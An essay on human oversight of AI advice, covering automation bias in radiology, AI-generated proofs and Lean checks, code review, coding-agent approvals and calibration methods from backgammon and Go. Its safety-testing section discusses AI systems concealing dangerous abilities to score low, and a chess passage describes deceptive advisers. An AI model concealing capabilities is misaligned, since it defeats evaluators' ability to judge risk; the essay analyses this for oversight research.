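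A newer study compared readings with and without a real commercial AI. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published it in July 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the AI. They had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*. With the AI, the share they caught of the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71 to 39 percent. But they did better with it on the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, giving the all-clear in 39 percent of readings instead of 21 percent.

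The Nottingham team attributes the missed cancers to automation bias and thinks readers can dismiss false alarms. Both results would also follow if the readers had called fewer mammograms suspicious the second time. Readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI flagged could distinguish the two explanations, because readers who were generally more reluctant to call a mammogram suspicious would have missed more of those too.

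AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a separate study in Milan, where radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's own estimate. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them, judged by the combined opinion of five specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and one reason is that they gave them too little weight. In the model that best fits their answers,

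$$\text{final odds}=(\text{own odds})^{0.88}\times(\text{AI's evidence})^{0.26}$$

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate is for a sick patient than for a healthy one. If the two opinions were independent, both exponents should be 1.

A radiologist who follows this formula can still lose right answers to bad advice. Take two patients whom she thinks are probably sick, while the AI's evidence points the other way:

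| Her own estimate | AI's evidence | What she should conclude | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3 to 1 against | 29% | 47% |
| 90% | 30 to 1 against | 23% | 74% |

She gives the AI too little weight with both patients. With the first, even a small change in her estimate takes it below 50 percent, and if the AI is wrong, she has given up a right answer. With the second, her estimate stays above 50 percent, and if the AI is right, she has kept a wrong answer. An experiment that counts changed answers will record over-reliance in the first case, while one that measures how far her estimate moved will show that she underweights the AI in both.

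This explains how both findings can be true. Mammogram categories are often close calls, so a little influence can change the answer. The suggestions were also single categories with no indication of uncertainty, whereas Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities. I doubt that influence on close calls explains all of a fall from 80 to 20 percent. The run of ten correct suggestions probably explains much of the remainder.

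Underweighting can waste good advice but can't explain why radiologists did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to another mistake: radiologists treat the AI's estimate as separate from their own when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a 30 percent chance of having it. If the radiologist has already seen the shadow that raised the AI's figure, and half of all patients with such a shadow are sick, she should lower her estimate. Treating the AI's figure as separate evidence would lead her to raise it instead, because 30 percent is above the average for all patients. When the AI's figure was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists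 can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

### Chess puzzles and lying advisers

Chess would suit such experiments well because puzzles have known answers and players have ratings, but researchers have rarely used it this way. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that human–AI collaboration was among the less explored subjects. They also point out that better play with a program's help does not prove that the partnership adds anything to what the program could do alone.

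Several experiments have compared advice with and without explanations:

| Study | Players and task | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) | 68 non-experts, nine games a day for three days | Suggested moves, with or without reasons |
| *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) | Learners solving simple tactical puzzles | Recommended moves with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one |
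| *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) | 30 puzzles per player | No strategy text, a human's or a language model's |

The empty explanations are a good control, since people may accept advice just because it comes with a reason. But these designs measure play and learning better than they measure reliance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the program recommended the best moves, so during practice a learner who obeyed blindly would do as well as one who understood. If a fifth of the recommendations were bad, the same puzzles would measure both how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

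In November 2023, members of the forum LessWrong ran an experiment closer to the problem of oversight. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with advice from three people. Two of them were trying to make him lose, and he did not know which one was honest.

One of the deceivers later described suggesting a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. He felt he had to keep defending it, because an honest adviser who believed in the move would not have backed down either. The player could therefore learn almost nothing from his persistence.

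A single game like this can show how a deceiver behaves, but we can learn very little from it about how well deception works. Suppose we think deceptive advisers are equally likely to cut a player's chance of winning from 60 to 30 percent or to make no difference. One loss would raise our confidence in the effect only from 50 to 64 percent. To detect even this large effect reliably, the organisers would need about 40 games with deceivers and 40 without, preferably with many different players.

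### Does expertise protect people?

Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions in mammography. After a wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but there were only five of them, and they still did far worse than after a correct suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues cite work in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which of the chest radiologists would benefit from AI assistance.

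Skill can also lead people to use AI advice too little. One of the strongest quiz teams made this error, while a weak team followed the AIs too much and the teams in the middle came closest to the right amount. With only nine teams, this is weak evidence. Most other research can't settle the question, because 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined used novices.

People's beliefs about their own ability may matter more than the ability itself. In a 2023 study of 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites this alongside later work in which people with a more accurate view of themselves relied on AI more sensibly. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from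 the AI.

Someone who disagrees with an AI has to compare its error rate with her own, and using AI may make her own harder to judge. Koch describes two experiments from 2026, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems of the kind used for law school admission. In the first, AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves most, but with AI help that difference shrank or vanished.

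Few of these experiments show how people should treat a superhuman system. The quiz AIs answered 30 to 80 percent of questions correctly, the simulated diagnostician was slightly worse than the doctors, and even the chest X-ray program was less accurate than about a fifth of the radiologists. Users often had knowledge that the AI lacked.

The same over-reliance rate can be a serious fault with one system and a minor one with another. Suppose the chess student, who is right 60 percent of the time, uses a program that is right 98 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 puzzles, she will be right and the program wrong about once, and the reverse will happen about 39 times. If she always follows the program, her over-reliance rate is 100 percent, but she loses only about one puzzle. If she rejects just a tenth of its right corrections, she loses about four. With the program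 in the first table, she would have lost ten by always following it.

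## Field evidence from mathematics, software and safety testing

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians faced a machine producing work in their field that they could not have produced and often could not follow, as professional Go players had since 2016. But a computer can check a proof completely if someone writes it in a formal language, and no such check exists for a Go move. Programmers who review AI-written code have only partial checks. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities have the hardest job, because their results may depend on whether the system cooperates.

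### Hundreds of proofs in a day

On 6 October OpenAI released papers that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

Many experts were in awe. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with the number theorist Alex Kontorovich saying, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions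 to two very different problems.

Sauer knew the trick well enough to see what the model had done with it, so he had better grounds for awe than Kasparov would have had for admiring Deep Blue's rook move. Kontorovich went on to check, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists him among the people who wrote their own computer-checkable proofs connected with the October results.

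Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Leech and colleagues estimate that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it offered answers to roughly 9 percent. The failures matter to anyone deciding whether to believe a particular proof. Suppose the model solves 340 of the 4,000 problems, and 1 percent of its 3,660 failures look like correct proofs. The release would then contain about 37 wrong proofs out of 377, or nearly 10 percent.

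Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Those 17 were 4.6 percent of the release. The true share of faulty papers was probably higher, because experts can't read 372 papers closely in four days.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Many of the papers came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 percent, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. The author of a Lean proof defines the objects involved, states the theorem and breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program to check. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same for a professor, an AI or a dishonest author, so people can decide whether the theorem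 is true without relying on beliefs about the author's hidden capability.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a good example. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that although a wave can focus sharply for an instant, it focuses much less when averaged over time. According to the Chinese news report *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026), OpenAI's model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October.

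Wang (2026) had as good a reason as anyone to look for a flaw in OpenAI's proof, because until then his own theorem on a related problem had given the best known results in several dimensions. In *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya*, he writes without hedging that the new proof supersedes his.

However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone typed in. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgets this when writing a theorem about *n* − 1 may end up with a valid proof of a theorem they didn't intend.

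The autumn's results also include smaller mismatches between a paper and its certificate. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean certificate proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The certificate therefore confirms that the hypothesis is false but doesn't cover the paper's strongest claim.

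Another case concerns the Calderón problem, the question of whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine the conductivity inside. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* notes that OpenAI's Lean proof in this area covers a different statement from the theorem in the paper's title. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had a verified result on the Calderón problem could easily credit OpenAI with the wrong result.

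When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Checking that match is much less work than checking the proofs. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes how a team formalised the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. People wrote and reviewed most of the definitions and main statements, while AI agents supplied the proofs. The library has about 650,000 lines, and a script confirms that the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A sceptic who trusts Lean has to study only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

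Anyone with the files can also rerun the check. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider did this within a week for OpenAI's November result on the Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing method.

Experts have not accepted every claimed Lean formalisation. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the paper was "riddled with errors". In September, experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines long. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. Errors also go unnoticed in human mathematics, and nobody could measure much of that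 error until machines checked the papers line by line.

A certificate also can't settle suspicions about how a company got its result. In September OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegation.

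### An expert without a certificate

David Harvey had to judge one of the October papers without a Lean proof. It gives a method for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had published an *n* log *n* method in 2021, and most experts believed no faster method was possible. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" and then explained why he thought it was plausible.

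He tried to read the paper, gave up, and spent two weeks asking an AI, Claude Fable 5.1, to explain it. He offered several reasons of unequal weight for taking the result seriously. One was OpenAI's record, which is a fair starting point but weak evidence for this kind of theorem, since most of the other surprising results were at least "supposed to be true".

Another argument was that thousands of AI sessions around the world had presumably checked the paper and found nothing wrong, since people would have heard about any error. The sessions may share a blind spot, as Go programs did with the ring attack, in which case a thousand checks could provide little more evidence than one.

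Harvey's questions are better evidence. The new method builds on his own, which he believes few people understand in full detail. He could therefore check Fable's answers on the parts he knew and use the results to judge how far to trust its other answers. He still understood only a small part of the paper, and concluded that the main result was "possibly correct". He wanted a Lean proof, with an expert to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

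Many people online made fun of how small the improvement was. The improvement divides the number of steps by (log *n*)<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is 2<sup>−182</sup> in the first version. Even for numbers with 2<sup>64</sup> bits, far more than anyone will ever multiply, this saves less than one step in 10<sup>54</sup>. But Harvey called it "gobsmackingly enormous", because for large enough numbers it exceeds every gain since 1971. He and the people laughing at it were judging it by different standards, as commentators on a Go move sometimes do.

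### Correct papers that their authors may not understand

On 11 September, before most of these results appeared, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration about AI companies' pursuit of famous problems. In the text Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" answers will leave no time for this.

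In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and he thinks groups of mathematicians could interpret an AI's work in the same way.

OpenAI adopted something like this in October, when it described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, agreed to study its refutation with Ryan Williams. The Computational Complexity blog called the hypothesis "toast", although the blogger had not verified the proof. Besides OpenAI's name, he was relying on a Lean proof and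 on simpler arguments that two other researchers had already posted.

Some of this work addresses questions that a certificate leaves open. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026) examines how a constant grows with the wave's frequency, *R*. The proof shows that a power of this constant grows at most like (log *R*)<sup>2</sup>, and an example shows that the same power grows at least like log *R*. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

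*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) urges mathematicians to write Lean proofs that people can also learn from. This takes far more care than getting a program to accept them.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their papers, separately from whether the papers are correct. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. A correct paper used to be good evidence that its authors understood it. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but an author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

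The committee said it was worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody can question a recording, and an author could rehearse an AI's explanation until it sounded fluent. Live interviews would be a better test, but the committee would struggle to hold enough. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even with a limit of five per author. The committee also expects reviewers to use AI to support their judgment without replacing it, which will be harder with twice as many papers.

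### Twice as many code changes

Software reviewers face the same rise in volume, and most of what they read has no proof of correctness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later undone did not rise.

This is good evidence against the worst fear, that AI would fill the code with changes that break immediately. But the share reverted depends both on how many changes are bad and on how many of those people notice. Suppose that before AI, 4 percent of changes were bad and developers caught and reverted half of them. The same 2 percent share afterwards could come from very different situations:

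| | Before AI | After, same quality and review | After, worse code and hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Reverted | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad and still in the code | 20 | 40 | 120 |

In the last column, the code has become twice as bad and reviewers notice half as many of the faults. These figures are invented, but the share of changes reverted is not enough to rule them out. Developers can also fix a bad change without reverting it. A target for the number of pull requests may lead them to split their work into smaller pieces, each less likely to cause trouble.

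The firm could learn more by taking a random sample of accepted changes and having two people review them thoroughly without seeing each other's notes. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. They have found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Doing this for changes accepted before and after the order would show whether the rate of hidden faults had gone up.

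### Fewer approvals by hand

A coding agent can ask its user's permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, or the user can let it proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with hundreds of sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

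The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users now supervise by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, though the fall in approvals alone could look like complacency. Supervising this way would be reasonable, because clicking "yes" fifty times in a row involves little actual review.

Less favorable explanations are also possible, however. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once they switch approvals off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions might therefore rise even if people were supervising less. Users who reach hundreds of sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

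Researchers cannot distinguish earned trust from complacency without knowing which turns were going wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 turns go wrong. A user who interrupts 9 of the 100 at random will stop about one of the bad ones. If an experienced user's 9 interruptions include 6 bad turns, she is choosing well and has good reason to skip the routine approvals. Laboratory studies of reliance count good and bad advice separately in this way, but usage logs rarely contain such a count.

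Researchers would also need to know what was at stake in each action. If a check takes ten seconds and always works, and a bad edit would take 20 minutes to repair, checking saves time only when more than about 1 edit in 120 is bad. If a bad command would destroy 200 hours of work, the same check saves time when more than 1 command in 72,000 is bad. A sensible user might therefore approve every edit automatically but insist on seeing every deletion. If deletions were rare, a count of approvals would show little difference between this user and one who approved everything automatically.

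Counts of withdrawn proofs, reverted changes and interrupted turns include only problems that somebody noticed or suspected. These counts fall when the AI improves, but also when people stop looking for problems. Field data can show how people's behaviour changes at a scale no experiment can match, but judging whether people have become better overseers also requires an estimate of the errors that everyone missed.

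### What a low score means

In safety testing, a worrying result is often easier to interpret than a reassuring one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a system can do it, at least sometimes. But a system might fail because it lacks the ability, because it is concealing what it can do, or because the test was poor, for example if the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a task with a mistake in it.

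Suppose testers think beforehand that there is a 40 percent chance that a system has some dangerous ability. A system without the ability would score low 95 percent of the time. How much a low score should reassure them depends on how often they think a system with the ability would also score low:

| What the testers assume | Low score if the system has the ability | Chance it has the ability after a low score |
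|---|---|---|
| The test is good and the system is trying | 10% | 7% |
| The test is poor | 60% | 30% |
| The system would conceal the ability | 95% | 40% |

The three groups of testers interpret the same low score differently. Those who assume it means inability may approve a dangerous system. Those who always blame the test will keep raising their estimate of what the system can do, and can waste months on an ability it doesn't have. Those who assume the system is hiding its ability learn nothing from the score, just as the observer who expects a hostile system to behave well until it matters learns nothing from its good behavior.

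Mathematicians have also made the mistake of relying on failed attempts. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a draft from two years earlier on why experts believed that certain problems had no fast solution. Its first reason is that many people had tried to find one. Their failure was informative only to the extent that they would have succeeded if a fast solution existed. The exponential-time hypothesis survived for 27 years, until a much stronger searcher tested it.

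Testers can help separate inability from a poor test by giving the system more time, better tools or extra practice. If the score rises, the first test was too weak. If it stays flat through several such improvements, inability becomes more likely. But a flat score is weaker evidence against concealment, unless the method would also have raised the score of a system that wasn't trying.

Good tests are also becoming harder to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the research group METR reports a "time horizon" for each AI system, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the system completes in half of its attempts. The best systems had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR put the current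 doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Timing people on tasks this long takes a lot of labor. If three skilled people each attempt 50 tasks of 27 hours, they need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. At METR's doubling time, if a set of tests took six months to prepare, the systems tested would have a time horizon about three times as long as that of systems available when the work began. Lee Sedol similarly relied on outdated evidence when he judged AlphaGo by games that were five months old.

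METR also found that on coding and optimisation tasks, systems usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Human results then can't show how much more the systems can do. Systems are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but testers have to judge that work themselves. If they don't understand an answer, they may mark it wrong and record a low score.

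## Calibration practices from games, and whether they carry over

Testers who can't follow an AI system's answer need a way to judge it without understanding it. Backgammon players had this problem in the early 1990s, when a program began making plays that experts had rejected for thirty years. They settled many of the arguments about these plays by having a computer play out the positions thousands of times.

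### Playing the position out

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board. The program TD-Gammon learned the game by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, by its designer, Tesauro (1995), describes how the program changed expert opinion about some opening rolls. Nearly every expert used to "slot" with these rolls, moving a single checker to a valuable point and risking a hit. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis by TD-Gammon in which splitting the two rear checkers did better. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared.

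Robertie's evidence was a backgammon rollout, in which a computer plays the position after each candidate move to the end several thousand times with different dice and compares the average results. This gives an observer evidence about the particular odd move, so they don't have to rely on how often odd moves are bad in general. The method needs a position that someone can set up again and a lot of computing, which in 1995 meant several hours for one decision.

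It takes so many games because luck dominates any single one. If results typically vary by 1.3 points around their average, and the computer plays out each of two moves *n* times, the measured difference between the moves has a typical error of

$$1.3\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

That is 0.18 points for 100 games per move and 0.04 points for 2,500, so only the longer rollout could reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points.

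One of TD-Gammon's strangest suggestions concerned a double four that Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Three world-class commentators approved of his play. TD-Gammon would instead have used half of the roll to advance two rear checkers that a human would have left alone. Its rollout favoured this move by nearly a tenth of a point, and most experts were willing to accept the result.

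No tournament results supported the move, and the program that chose it had also played out the games used to check it. Such a check is more reliable than it sounds, because TD-Gammon made similar errors about similar positions. Its estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the errors largely cancelled when it compared two moves. Experts even trusted rollouts by a mediocre commercial program for most ordinary moves. They trusted these rollouts less for decisions about doubling the stakes, which depend on how good a position is, not just on which of two positions is better.

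The dice also help because they expose a program that trains against itself to a wide range of positions. Tesauro warned that without them, the program might develop "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". KataGo's trouble with rings of stones fits that description, and KataGo might well miss the danger again if it played both sides of a rollout.

Rollouts also helped experts decide when not to follow TD-Gammon. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, used them to examine all the difficult decisions in dozens of its games. He concluded that its judgment was far better than his own in complicated positions, but that a person could often find a better play by calculation in some technical positions. A player who knew this could assume a different error rate for TD-Gammon in each kind of position.

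### Asking for a refutation

A Go player who prefers her own move can play it against the engine and see how it replies. If the reply captures her stones, she can see what she missed. If the engine only lowers her score by half a point, she has nothing to check and must decide again whether to trust it. Over time, as she understands more refutations, fewer good moves should look odd to her.

The reply can also give her a reason for the engine's move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which a grandmaster wanted to put his bishop on e3. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, first played it to g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. AlphaZero's plan included a queen sacrifice a few moves later, which is good for White if the pawn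 is on h6 but loses if it is still on h7. By setting up both versions, a player can see that the pawn's position is the reason for the detour.

Nobody seems to have tested this habit on its own. Professional Go players improved after they got engines they could query, but the improvement may have other explanations. Morse told Lantz that players who look at the engine's answer first never form a question to ask it.

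### Getting a second opinion

A deeper search or another engine is a quick way to check a move, but its usefulness depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the original analysis. Suppose an odd move has a 20 percent chance of being bad, and a second engine wrongly flags 5 percent of good moves. If its training was very different from the first engine's, it might flag 90 percent of the first engine's bad moves. If their training was similar, it might flag only 30 percent. When the second engine doesn't flag the move, the chance that the move is bad falls to about 3 percent in the first case but only to about 16 percent in the second. Under the earlier assumptions, further checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 10 percent, so she should still look further in the second case.

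A person who hasn't seen the AI's answer can be a more independent judge. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI answer separately, and that a second person decides when the two disagree. They simulated this by recombining recorded answers from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgments about deepfakes. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Their proposed arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

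| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person advised by the AI is right | Independent second person is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

The advised people mostly kept their first answers, which helped them when the AI was wrong. The second person had no first answer to stick to, and did better overall because the AI was usually right.

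This method can do harm when the AI is far better than the people. It amounts to a majority vote between two people and the AI. If the AI is right with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and each person with probability *p*<sub>H</sub>, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, the vote is right with probability

$$p_H\,p_A+p_H\big[p_H(1-p_A)+(1-p_H)\,p_A\big]$$

If an AI is right 98 percent of the time and two people are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 83 percent of the time. The vote beats the AI alone only if each person is right more than 87.5 percent of the time. Two amateurs should therefore not outvote KataGo, though two people who understand rings of stones could sensibly do so in positions that contain them.

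### Measuring the machine

A handicap measures the gap in strength between a person and an engine. The person takes a bigger head start until they win about half their games. Morse takes 35 extra points when he practises against KataGo, while Shin had about 18 in his match. These figures help people estimate the engine's average strength more accurately, but not judge whether a particular move is right.

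Even the average takes many games to measure. Shin won two games out of three, which is compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. TD-Gammon's matches were also too short to measure its strength precisely. Its first version lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games, and a later version lost by 1 point over 40 games. If the score of a game typically varies by 2 points, the average over 40 games has a typical error of about 0.3 points per game, so luck could account for the apparent improvement. Robertie's estimate that the later version was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans must also have depended on his opinion of its moves.

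People can learn where an engine is weak by collecting positions it misjudges. Members of an online group about computer Go look for positions where KataGo gets a fight wrong, usually a very complicated one over whether a group of stones can survive, so that its developers can train it on them. The collection gives observers a better idea of the error rate in such positions, but not of how often the engine errs overall, because people submit only the failures. Estimating the overall rate would also require a random sample of positions. The collection goes out of date as soon as the training works, and the retrained program may still fail on variations of the same positions.

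Operators can address suspicion by releasing logs. A record of the settings, the number of playouts and the moves the search considered can show whether somebody intervened or turned on a special mode. The evidence for releasing logs comes from a few cases. KataGo's records showed that Morse was wrong about the tesuji, and IBM's delay in releasing Deep Blue's logs prolonged the dispute with Kasparov. Logs work best if the operator can't edit them afterwards. For example, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of each log right after the game and the full log later.

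A score in points helps people judge how serious a mistake would be. Some Go broadcasts now show both KataGo's win rate and its expected margin. Viewers can check the margin, unlike the win rate, against their own count of the territory. Suppose KataGo gives White a lead of 16.5 points, and a viewer who counts the settled territory finds a lead of 8. The other 8.5 points must come from the unsettled parts of the board, so she knows where to look if she disagrees.

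The evidence that readable scores help comes mainly from players' experience, but people in other fields seem to benefit from similar information. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on planning meals for diabetes, people answered more accurately when the AI showed how confident it was. Questions from the AI that encouraged people to reflect produced no detectable improvement, but with only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

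### Giving a verdict before seeing the machine's

An observer who writes down her own answer before the machine influences her can later measure how good her judgment was and see when she had no idea. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people chose "I don't know" about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. When they had money at stake, the rate with advice rose only to 7 percent. A form for recording first answers should therefore include "I can't tell".

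People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be influenced by it when they revise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who made their own estimate first still gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight. They moved towards its figure whether that made their answers better or worse. Committing first may also make people stubborn. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people adopted the AI's answer in only a third of the cases where they disagreed with it and it was right. Recording a first answer is most useful when somebody later compares it with the truth.

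### A log of twenty odd outputs

Here is an invented log. Each time an output looks odd, an overseer writes down the chance that it is bad, and then a reliable check reveals the truth. After twenty outputs, her record looks like this:

| Her stated chance that it is bad | Outputs | Bad ones she expected | Bad ones found | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 70% | 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 21% |
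| 40% | 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 7% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1% |

She expected about ten bad outputs and found four. If her stated chances had been right, four or fewer would turn up in less than one in 1,000 such logs, so she is almost certainly too suspicious. But her doubts still help identify bad outputs, since all four were among those she doubted most.

The last column keeps her ranking but divides her odds by nine, so 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 50 percent (1 to 1). Dividing all the odds by the same number is the right correction if she has been using the wrong error rate for the system. Here, this is equivalent to lowering her estimate of that rate from about 16 percent to 2 percent. If the outputs in the log that she rated at 90 percent had been bad no more often than those she rated at 5 percent, a better estimate of the error rate wouldn't have helped, and she would have needed to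 learn more about the subject.

One way to score such a log is to square the gap between each stated chance and the outcome (1 if bad, 0 if good), then average the results. Lower scores are better. She scores 0.23, worse than the 0.16 she would have got by saying 20 percent every time. The corrected chances score 0.10, but that overstates their accuracy because the correction comes from the same twenty outputs.

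Twenty outputs are enough to show that she is too suspicious, but not to measure her error precisely. If four of the twenty are bad, the true share of bad outputs among odd ones could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. The log also leaves out bad outputs that look natural. In the earlier example of an expert and an engine, only about 1 natural-looking move in 117 was bad, so she would need to check hundreds of natural-looking outputs to learn much about how often they are bad.

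### Making people think, and choosing when

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time made suggestions and explained them. Some people saw the suggestions and explanations at once, while the others had to click for them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

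| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
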